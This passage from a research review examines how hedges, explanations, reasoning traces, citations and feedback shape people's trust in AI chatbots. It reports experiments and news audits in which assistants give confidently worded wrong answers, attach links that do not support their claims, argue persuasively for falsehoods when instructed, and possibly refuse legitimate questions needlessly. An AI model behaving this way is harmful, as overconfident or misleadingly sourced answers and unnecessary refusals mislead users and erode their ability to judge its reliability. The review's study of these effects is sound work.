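Some of this effect may have come from the explanations' content. The researchers asked the models to write why they were unsure, so the hedged explanations often contained reasons for doubt. For a question about colliding carts, GPT-3.5 had the right answer, A, but its explanation began by doubting A and ended by calling D correct. Readers who lowered their estimates after reading that were responding to the argument as well as the hedging. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models instead rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved readers' estimates there too, which suggests that hedges matter even when the argument stays roughly the same.

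In this experiment, longer explanations also raised readers' confidence without improving their judgement. Readers gave long explanations the highest estimates, followed by short explanations and then bare statements. A short explanation adds a reason as well as words, so comparing it with a bare statement doesn't isolate the effect of length. Comparing long and short explanations is a better test because both give reasons, although a longer explanation may give more of them.

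Readers' estimates had an AUC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned "sure" and "not sure" regardless of whether the model was likely to be right, so the words often misled readers who believed them.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if a model said "not sure" only when its own probability was low. They used a simple rule, in which p is the model's confidence in its answer:

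$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{not sure} & p\le\theta_1\\ \text{somewhat sure} & \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{sure} & p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with a confidence of 0.5 would come with "not sure" and one with 0.9 would come with "sure".

The researchers simulated this rule with ratings from the second experiment instead of having participants use a chatbot that followed it. They kept the ratings where the wording matched what the rule would have chosen and discarded the rest. For example, if GPT-3.5 had a confidence of 0.5 in an answer, they kept the ratings from people who had seen that answer with "not sure" and discarded those from people who had seen it with "sure".

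| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, readers of matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| AUC, model's own probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Calibration error, readers of ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, readers of matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Calibration error, model's own probabilities | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

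Matched wording closed between a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap. It could hardly have closed the whole gap, because three phrases convey less detail than a probability. With GPT-4o mini, readers ended up better calibrated than the model, which was somewhat underconfident.

The researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure the improvement, which inflates the measured improvement. But when they averaged the results for GPT-3.5 over all the thresholds they tried, the AUC was 0.65 and the calibration error 0.20, both better than with ordinary explanations. A real chatbot might do better than the simulation, because participants had seen "sure" and "not sure" attached to answers at random and so had no chance to learn that the words could be informative.

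When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants better estimated whether its multiple-choice answers were correct, but the answers they then chose themselves were no more accurate. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

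This is what the theory predicts for people who know much less than the AI. A hedge helps such a reader only if she has a better alternative, and she can't work out which of the other three options is right just from learning that option A is probably wrong.

### What should carry over to newer models

All three models are now old, and the size of their calibration gap is a poor guide to current models, because the gap depends on how accurate a model is and how it usually words its explanations. If a model is right 95% of the time and readers estimate 85% on average, they are underestimating it.

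Readers' responses to wording and length should change more slowly than models do, because they depend on reading habits. But people who have used chatbots for several years may have learned to discount long explanations. They may also be better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, since they have had more practice but the mistakes of stronger models may be harder to spot.

### First-person and impersonal hedges

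Readers can often check an answer, and a hedge may encourage them to do so. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any sources they liked. The researchers chose questions that most people couldn't answer from memory and that popular search engines didn't answer immediately.

One group worked without an AI. The other three saw answers, with links, from a fictional search engine called "AI System A". The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of them were wrong. One of these three groups saw only plain answers. For the other two, the researchers added hedges to half the answers at random, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

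| | No AI | Plain answers | Some impersonal hedges | Some first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Final answer was right | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Belief that the AI is trustworthy (1–5) | – | 3.90 | 4.00 | 3.86 |
| Wish to use the AI (1–5) | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

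People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and were right more often than people who saw only plain answers. They were also less confident in its answers and less inclined to use it. Impersonal hedges shifted agreement, accuracy and confidence in the same directions as first-person hedges did, but those differences could be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of words matters. Their evidence is good for people's wish to use the AI, which was clearly lower with first-person hedges than with impersonal ones. The evidence is much weaker for accuracy, because the direct comparison between the two kinds of hedge found no clear difference. When hedged answers were compared with plain ones within each group, the impersonal hedge appeared to have the larger effect, lowering agreement with an answer by about 14 points. The first-person hedge lowered it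 by about 6 points, which was not clearly different from zero.

Participants' comments suggest why first-person hedges put people off. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of those who saw first-person hedges blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group was more likely to say the question was hard or the AI had found conflicting information. A reader who takes "I'm not sure" as a sign of weakness has some reason to try another source next time. Yet both groups rated the AI about as trustworthy as people who saw no hedges did.

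The people without an AI did at least as well as any other group, and took less time than people who saw plain answers (1.6 minutes per question compared with 2.1). They resemble the expert in the earlier example, who knows more than the AI and loses accuracy by following it. Seeing the AI's plain answer raised accuracy from 78% to 89% when the AI was right, and lowered it from 65% to 33% when the AI was wrong. The AI was unusually bad, and a better one could easily have made people more accurate.

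### How much doubt to express

Xu, Song and Lee (2025) varied how much doubt an AI expressed while it helped 156 people play Codenames, a game in which players guess words from a clue. The AI used phrases such as "I'm sure that" and "It could be". A medium level of uncertainty produced more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than either a high or a low level, however accurate the AI was.

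The result for performance is puzzling. A constant level of doubt can only make a player follow more or fewer suggestions, so a very accurate AI should help most when it sounds sure, and a very inaccurate one when it sounds doubtful. Perhaps the accuracy levels in the study were too close together to show this, or perhaps mild doubt made players think harder about each suggestion. One guessing game is not enough evidence to recommend a middling tone for every chatbot, and Xu and colleagues advise developers to put accuracy first, especially for difficult tasks.

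### When an explanation helps

Explanations can increase over-reliance on an AI, even though they let readers look for mistakes in its reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people agree more with an AI whether or not it was right, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). The AI systems in that experiment classified the sentiment of texts and answered questions. Kim and colleagues report that displaying the AI's numerical confidence did improve people's performance in the experiment.

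Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) replied that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking easier. The novice in the earlier example looks up an answer only if it has more than a 15% chance of being wrong, so she never checks the AI's "sure" answers, 10% of which are wrong. If an explanation halved the effort of checking, her threshold would fall to 7.5%, and she would start checking the "sure" answers too.

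The effect of an explanation therefore depends largely on whether the reader can check it. Someone who asks a chatbot to split a restaurant bill can follow the written sums faster than she can do them herself. If she asks whether two medicines are safe together, she may be unable to check an account of how the liver breaks them down.

A later study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), seems to support both sides. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations from language models increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. Inconsistencies are easier to check than most mistakes, because noticing that two sentences contradict each other takes little effort and no knowledge of the subject.

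Readers can't reliably identify wrong answers by looking for contradictions. A fluent model may produce a consistent explanation for a false answer, and the explanation about the colliding carts contradicted itself even though the original answer was right.

### Visible reasoning

Many newer models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Some chatbots show users this "reasoning trace", and others show a summary. A trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but earlier research cited by Palod and colleagues found that it isn't always faithful.

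Palod and colleagues tested whether reasoning traces help readers judge answers. They recruited five groups of 25 high-school graduates and showed each person eight problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered four of the problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants said whether each answer was right and earned a small bonus for each correct judgement.

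| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. Taken at face value, these results show that traces helped. They don't support the paper's conclusion that traces, like one-sided arguments, persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are right.

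The one-sided arguments increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though only by about four points for the wrong ones. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. That applies to every difference in the right-hand column, including the apparent benefit of giving arguments for and against. Only the 15-point rise in accepting right answers with a trace, compared with the answer-only group, is clearly larger, and even that is less certain than it looks because each person made several judgements.

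Palod and colleagues' measure of "false trust" is also easy to misread. It is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, compared with 41.9% for those who saw a trace and 43.9% for those who saw a one-sided argument.

The helpfulness ratings are more troubling than the acceptance rates. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 57% of the traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not have been a record of R1's reasoning. Participants seem to have rated how satisfying the arguments were.

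Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. In those cases, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they didn't find the trace helpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. They may have rejected those answers because the trace was hard to follow, or called the trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

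Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, varied both the quality of an AI's reasoning and its tone. Each of 800 participants saw one example in which an AI judged whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable and explained why. Some explanations were sound, while others left out an important step, contradicted themselves or included invented details. The tone was hedged, neutral or confident. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the AI with similar judgements.

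Readers reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound explanations. Readers can therefore catch some bad reasoning, but missing steps are much harder to notice than contradictions or invented details.

A confident tone, compared with a neutral one, made participants less likely to report errors. By the study's estimate, if half of readers would report an error in a neutral explanation, about 38% would report it in a confident one. But the confident tone had no clear effect on agreement or trust.

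This seems to conflict with the strong effect of "sure" and "not sure" in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. One possible reason is that people have their own views on moral questions and may accept or reject a verdict whatever its tone. Another is that each of Park and colleagues' participants saw only one explanation, whereas readers in the earlier experiment saw all three levels of certainty many times and could compare their wording. If hedges work mainly by letting readers compare answers, a chatbot that always used the same tone would influence its readers less than these experiments with mixed wording suggest.

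### Sources that nobody opens

Links can make an answer seem better supported even to readers who don't follow them. Sohn (2025) cites earlier findings that displaying a citation can increase trust even when the source is irrelevant, and that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations don't support the answer. People who checked a mismatched source reported much lower trust.

In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw the AI's answers said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of the questions, but they had clicked on a link for only about one-third. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant described assuming the AI's answer was right if a link's title gave the same answer.

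Judging a source by its title is not entirely careless, because the title is some evidence of what the page says. This habit may also help explain why sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in the 2025 study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. A title that contradicts the answer is as easy to notice as a contradiction in an explanation. But if the title only sounds relevant, the reader has to open the page to find out whether it supports the answer.

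### The hedge itself or more care in general

A hedge could make readers doubt the answer it comes with, or it could remind them that the AI is fallible and make them more careful with all its answers. Only the second effect can protect readers from mistakes that the AI states confidently.

Readers respond to the hedge itself. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants saw answers from a single model and judged those marked "not sure" less likely to be correct. If the hedges had only made people more careful in general, participants would have lowered their estimates for the other answers too.

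The medical experiment makes it possible to look for both effects, because people in the two hedging groups also saw plain answers. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues estimated how often people reached the right answer in each case.

| Group | AI right, plain | AI right, hedged | AI wrong, plain | AI wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | – | 33.0% | – |
| Some impersonal hedges | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |
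| Some first-person hedges | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |

Impersonal hedges seem to have affected only how people treated the answers that contained them. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the impersonal-hedge group were no more accurate than people who never saw a hedge. In the first-person group, accuracy on these answers was about 11 points higher than in the group without hedges, which suggests that seeing "I'm not sure" on some answers made people more careful with the rest.

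Kim and colleagues did not test that difference, and it could be due to chance. But it would fit with these participants being no less accurate when the AI was right. People who merely distrusted the AI would have rejected more of its right answers, while people who checked more could have caught its mistakes and kept the answers that held up. These participants reported searching the internet more often for hedged answers (34% of the time) than for plain ones (23%).

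Confident tone in Park and colleagues' experiment also seems to have affected how careful people were, since it changed how many errors they reported but not their agreement. But marking uncertainty doesn't always make people check more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that one detailed way of showing uncertainty led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, perhaps because they relied on the AI's markings instead.

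The direct effect of a hedge is therefore well supported, while the evidence for general care is only suggestive. The direct effect can do harm as well as good. In the medical experiment, an impersonal hedge raised readers' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 points when the AI was right. Because the AI was wrong half the time, hedging at random slightly raised accuracy overall. If readers reacted the same way to a better AI, random hedges would reduce their accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, each hedge would lower readers' accuracy by about 9 points on average. For first-person hedges, the break-even point would be about 74%, and the average loss at 90% about 2 points.

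## Experiments on whether trust corrects itself over repeated use

Someone who believes a confident wrong answer may later find out it was wrong and read the next one more carefully. Most of the experiments with scores and wording could not show whether this happens, because participants using the AI did not learn which answers were right during the experiment.

### Five conversations with one adviser

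Jones and colleagues had people consult the same AI adviser five times and measured whether its record affected how readily they followed its advice. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, half of them about physics, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were tricky, and students got about half right. Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, usually for a minute or two, and answered them again.

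The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Depending on the student's group, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the student saw the right answer after each one. In the fifth, the model argued against every student's own answer, and the researchers counted how many students switched to the model's answer.

A second experiment, with 128 students, left out the feedback. A third, with 420, assigned feedback at random and made the AI's task harder in the last conversation. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student had been unsure about, and the AI argued for the right answer about half the time. In the third, the last question was one that students had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the AI always argued against their answer.

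The table shows how many students adopted the AI's answer in the last conversation.

| Student's own answer | Feedback | AI always right before | AI right half the time | AI never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Students who received feedback followed an AI with a perfect record far more often than one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the AI's record made no clear difference, and chance could easily explain even the gap between 38% and 48%.

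Feedback did not always stop students from following an unreliable AI. Of the unsure students who had just seen the AI fail four times, 61% still adopted its answer, although they afterwards rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. On a two-option question, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because you can pick the other option. But these students averaged only 21% confidence in their own answers, and a well-argued case may have seemed better than a guess.

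Learning that the AI had been right four times made students more likely to believe its first mistake. With this feedback, 67% gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, compared with 38% without it. Relying on an adviser with a perfect record is sensible, so this over-reliance looks bad only in hindsight. But experience with a good AI won't protect people from its rare errors.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out with high trust in AI and lose it when they see mistakes, instead of building it up. The students who were unsure of their answers fit this description, but those of them who got no feedback already followed the AI about 90% of the time, so feedback about a good record could raise agreement almost no further. Among students who were sure of their answers, feedback about a good record raised agreement by 29 points and feedback about a bad one lowered it by 27.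 Part of the apparent asymmetry between gaining and losing trust may therefore be a ceiling effect.

These experiments varied the AI's accuracy and the feedback, but not how certain the AI sounded, so they test whether people correct their trust, not whether an overconfident tone distorts it. In the transcripts, the AI persuaded people less often when it appealed to authority, but the link was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for other features of the conversation. The AI also had instructions to persuade people, even of falsehoods, whereas most chatbot errors are presumably accidental.

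### Bare hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, about half the students received one-line hints instead of conversations. Each hint named an answer without giving reasons. In the last round, hints persuaded 17% of students, compared with 42% for conversations. But when students got feedback, a good record made hints more persuasive too. They followed 25% of hints from an AI that had always been right and 6% from one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So people can learn how often a source is right without conversing with it. Conversation seems to make an answer more persuasive whatever the AI's record.

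In a fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. In the last conversation, they ended up agreeing with the AI 90% of the time if it had a perfect record and 55% of the time if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

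The AI's advantage over human advisers more likely came from the quality of its arguments than from people trusting AI more than each other. Like the AI, the human advisers had to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned, and many could not explain it well. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had. About half of those talking to a person thought they were talking to an AI, and this belief made no clear difference to how often they were persuaded.

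### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

A reader without feedback still has her own opinions, and she can notice how often an adviser shares them. Suppose she is right with probability a on two-option questions, the adviser is right with probability b, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree})=ab+(1-a)(1-b)$$

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%, so the advisers differ by 20 points in accuracy but only 8 in agreement. If she is guessing, she will agree with each half the time and learn nothing about which is more accurate. She can learn more by giving extra weight to questions she is sure about, since an adviser who disagrees with her there is probably wrong.

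Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people judge advisers this way. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, then heard opinions beginning "I'm sure" or "I think" from four virtual advisers. They met each adviser about 100 times. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when it said "I'm sure", while the other used the phrase regardless of whether it was right.

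Even the participants without feedback were influenced more by the more accurate advisers and by those whose "I'm sure" was dependable. This suggests that people can learn whether a speaker's confidence is reliable without being told the answers. But the group without feedback had only 23 people, and there was no clear sign that they gave extra weight to the dependable advisers' "I'm sure" in particular, so they may have just trusted those advisers more in general.

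The method fails when advisers share the reader's mistakes. In the second experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately, so some advisers often agreed with participants but weren't often right. Participants without feedback rated advisers who often agreed with them as more competent and didn't clearly distinguish accurate advisers from inaccurate ones, though accuracy still had a small effect on their behavior. Even participants with feedback somewhat favored advisers who often agreed with them.

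In a third experiment, three advisers were equally accurate and equally likely to agree with participants overall, but differed in when they agreed. Without feedback, participants tended to prefer the adviser who agreed most when they were already sure. With feedback, they rated that adviser lowest and favoured the one who agreed more often when they were unsure, which made that adviser more useful.

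A chatbot probably makes some of the same errors as its users, because it learns from writing that contains common misconceptions. Jones and colleagues also list agreeableness among the chatbot features that could produce misplaced trust. If a chatbot agrees with a user because she has revealed her opinion, its agreement is no evidence that she is right.

These results help explain why students without feedback learned so little about their AI adviser. Jones and colleagues designed the first four conversations so that students couldn't judge the AI's accuracy by whether it agreed with them. The AI agreed with each student twice and disagreed twice, regardless of its accuracy, on questions that the student had answered confidently but got right only half the time. Across the whole study, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People asking about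 a subject they know well should have better evidence for judging an adviser, and they may notice a bad one sooner.

People can reject a bad argument without coming to distrust its source. In the third experiment's early conversations without feedback, students adopted the AI's answer 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Yet in the last conversation, they followed the AI that had argued for falsehoods as often as the one that had always been right. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answers but not to hold the disagreement against the AI.

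In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), people classified images with advice that became much less accurate for part of the experiment. Peters and Scharlau expected trust to fall, but after the decline, self-reported trust rose and distrust fell. Because the decline was temporary, these ratings may partly reflect the advice that came after it.

### Five confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, varied expressed confidence over time. Their betting game had 60 questions about invented facts, so that nobody could know the answers. For each question, players saw a simulated AI's answer with a confidence percentage, judged whether it was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the result.

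In ordinary rounds, the AI was right 70% of the time. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong. The paper calls these rounds calibrated, but the AI was underconfident, with an average confidence of about 57%. The scores were useful because they helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and every answer with confidence above 55% was right.

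One group saw only ordinary rounds. A second saw ten ordinary rounds, then five wrong answers with confidence between 70% and 100%, then 45 more ordinary rounds. A third saw the same sequence, except that the five answers were right and had confidence between 10% and 40%.

Players who saw the confident mistakes bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents for those who saw only ordinary rounds. They also judged the AI's answers correctly less often (78% of the time, compared with 89%). When the AI expressed needless doubt, bets fell less, but winnings fell almost as much. After the five unusual rounds, players won about 4.2 cents per question if the AI had expressed too much doubt and 4.0 if it had expressed too much confidence, compared with 5.2 in the ordinary group.

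Another experiment varied the number of confident mistakes.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, up to question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
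| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single mistake had no clear effect on bets, but three or more did. After five mistakes, players eventually judged the AI's answers almost as well as people who had seen no mistakes, yet their bets did not recover. Players in this game bet on their own judgement, so a low bet suggests that the player doubted her reading of the scores. This caution reduced their earnings, because someone who judges correctly 90% of the time gains, on average, 80% of her stake and would earn more by betting more.

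The slow recovery is hard to justify from the share of confident mistakes alone. That share fell from a third of the answers these players had seen after 15 questions to a twelfth after 60, but their bets hardly changed. Players may reasonably have feared another run of mistakes, since nobody had told them why the AI had failed or that the problem was over.

Distrust also spread to other kinds of question. Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics and put the confident mistakes in only one of the two. Bets on that kind of question fell by 0.94 cents, and bets on the other kind fell by 0.53 cents. People did distinguish between the subjects, but over half of the loss carried over to the subject without confident mistakes.

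The game took less than seven minutes on average, so it can't show whether distrust lasts for days. It does expose a gap in the case for exaggerating an AI's confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that exaggeration could improve decisions, but they did not study how trust changes as people see confident answers turn out wrong.

### Self-confidence that drifts towards the AI's

Working with an AI may also distort people's sense of their own accuracy. In the 2025 experiment by Li and colleagues, 270 people predicted whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. The AI's confidence averaged 80.4%, and it was right 80% of the time.

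While they worked with the AI, participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's confidence of 80.4%. This happened whether the AI advised them, worked as an equal partner or made the decisions while they watched. Without feedback, the shift lasted through the final 40 cases and did not clearly weaken. When participants got feedback after every case, their self-confidence in the final stage was no longer clearly closer to the AI's than it had been at the start.

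The AI's confidence roughly matched its own accuracy but was much too high for its users, who were right only 64% of the time on their own. About three-quarters of them were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. In the first stage, more confident people were slightly more likely to be accurate (a correlation of 0.17), but in the later stages that link was too weak to distinguish from chance. An AI's well-calibrated confidence can therefore still make users worse at judging their own accuracy.

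Among people who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence rejected more of its right answers (a correlation of 0.34) and accepted fewer of its wrong ones (−0.23). Their final decisions were also less accurate. This fits the idea that more confident users resist an AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones, although the correlations don't prove that the drift caused the resistance.

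The evidence that people were copying the AI's level of confidence is also incomplete. Everyone saw the same AI, so there was no group whose AI had an average confidence of 60%, and no group that did the second stage without an AI. Practice alone might have made people more confident. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI's level came down, which a general rise in confidence wouldn't explain. But people who give unusually high ratings often give lower ones later, even if nothing has influenced them.

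### When over-trust lasts and when it reverses

Over-trust is most likely to last when a reader has neither feedback nor a firm opinion. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students in this position followed an AI 89% of the time even though it had always been wrong. The rate was 61% with feedback alone and 48% with a firm opinion alone. It fell as low as 21%, which was not clearly above chance, only among students who had both. People who ask a chatbot about something they don't know usually lack a firm opinion and often lack feedback too.

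Over-trust can also persist despite accurate feedback if the AI is usually right. Each correct answer gives the reader a good reason to accept the next one, and if every answer sounds equally sure, she can't tell from experience which one will be wrong.

Trust is more likely to fall too far when people discover several confident mistakes close together. Losing trust is the right response if the AI is bad, as it was for the students whose adviser was always wrong. In the betting game, the AI went back to normal, so the same kind of caution became costly. A reader who has just seen five mistakes cannot easily tell whether the AI will keep making them.

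She may also have less chance to find out than the players, who learned after every question whether the AI was right, however little they bet. Someone who has stopped asking a chatbot for advice gets no such feedback.

### Where feedback is quick, late or absent

Some everyday uses of chatbots provide quick feedback. A program written by a chatbot may crash the first time it runs, and a customer who relies on the wrong opening hours from a chatbot will find the shop closed. But quick feedback doesn't reveal every mistake. A program may run without crashing but give a wrong total on the last day of each leap year, and its owner will count it as a success.

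Jones and colleagues cite financial, dietary and career advice as cases where feedback comes late. If a person asks one such question a day and each result takes three months to appear, she will receive about 90 answers before learning how the first one turned out. If the AI has been overconfident throughout, she may then discover several mistakes in quick succession, which is the pattern that did the most damage in the betting game.

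Users can also learn the outcome without learning whether the advice was good. A job application may fail because the chatbot wrote a poor letter or because another applicant was better qualified, and the results of business decisions have similarly mixed causes. For questions about history, politics or personal relationships, users may never find out clearly whether the answer was right.

Many people use one chatbot for all of these things. Distrust spread from mathematics to trivia in the betting game, so trust may spread too. A programmer who has seen a chatbot's code work hundreds of times could trust its account of a medieval war too much, although no experiment described here tested that.

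## Audits, conversation records and interviews

In most of these experiments, researchers decided how sure the AI would sound and asked people to judge each answer. A commercial chatbot's wording depends on its training instead, and users may act on an answer without judging it.

### Audits of news answers

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes a test of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center in February 2025. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, for 1,600 queries in all. The tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of these excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

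The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. To judge confidence, the researchers looked for phrases such as "it appears" and for admissions that the tool could not find the article. They say most tools rarely used such wording, but they give a count only for ChatGPT. It misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt 15 times and never declined to answer. Even if all 15 expressions of doubt came with wrong answers, 119 of the 134 mistakes (89%) carried no warning.

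The tools gave wrong answers over 60% of the time. Fortune (2025) reported that they were "confidently wrong" that often, but the figure includes all wrong answers, regardless of how confidently they were worded. It is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because few people ask a chatbot to trace an excerpt and the researchers ran each query only once.

The paid models Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers than their free counterparts but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often. Copilot declined more questions than it answered, although none of the publishers had blocked its web crawler. Some of those refusals may have been needless, but the test can't show how many, because nobody knows what Copilot would have answered. CJR also doesn't say how many right answers were hedged. The audit is therefore much better evidence of overconfidence than of underconfidence.

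BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) used more typical questions, chosen from ones audiences had asked. The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025 and rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers), followed by accuracy problems (20%).

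The journalists did not rate overconfidence, so the evidence for it comes from their comments rather than these percentages. Gemini told the Finnish broadcaster that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space and that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. In fact, two astronauts had recently spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days, after their spacecraft malfunctioned. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students were much better at resisting an unreliable AI if they had a firm opinion of their own, and an answer like Gemini's could lead a user to abandon one. The BBC/EBU toolkit released alongside the report lists an over-confident tone and refusals to answer legitimate questions as separate types of error.

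Some questions were much harder for the assistants than others. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake. If the assistants' wording had reflected this difference, they would have sounded much less sure about the earthquake. The comments suggest that they often sounded sure regardless, but nobody scored the wording for each question, so the audit can't show how well the wording distinguished good answers from bad ones.

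The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. BBC/EBU cite a finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, that false information became more common as chatbots stopped declining questions. But the BBC's own figures don't fit that pattern well. Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13 refusals in the first study and refused none of the BBC's questions in the second, yet the share of its answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. This shows that fewer refusals need not mean more errors, but not that answering everything is harmless, because the model behind Gemini had probably improved between the studies.

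### Links as decoration

The Finnish journalists called references "ceremonial citations" if they made an answer look well researched but didn't support its claims. Perplexity's answer to the Norwegian broadcaster about the earthquake came with 19 links but referred to only three of them in the text. Its answer to a Belgian broadcaster's question about the Gulf of America had nine links, including one to a 2012 article on a mumps outbreak. Experiments have found that links can persuade readers who don't open them, so a long list may raise trust in an answer without supporting it.

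The design may have made this problem look worse. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which could encourage irrelevant citations. The raters also had reason to be strict, because they worked for organisations that are worried about losing their audience to AI and are pressing developers to change. Still, the many examples they give of missing or unrelated sources are hard to dismiss.

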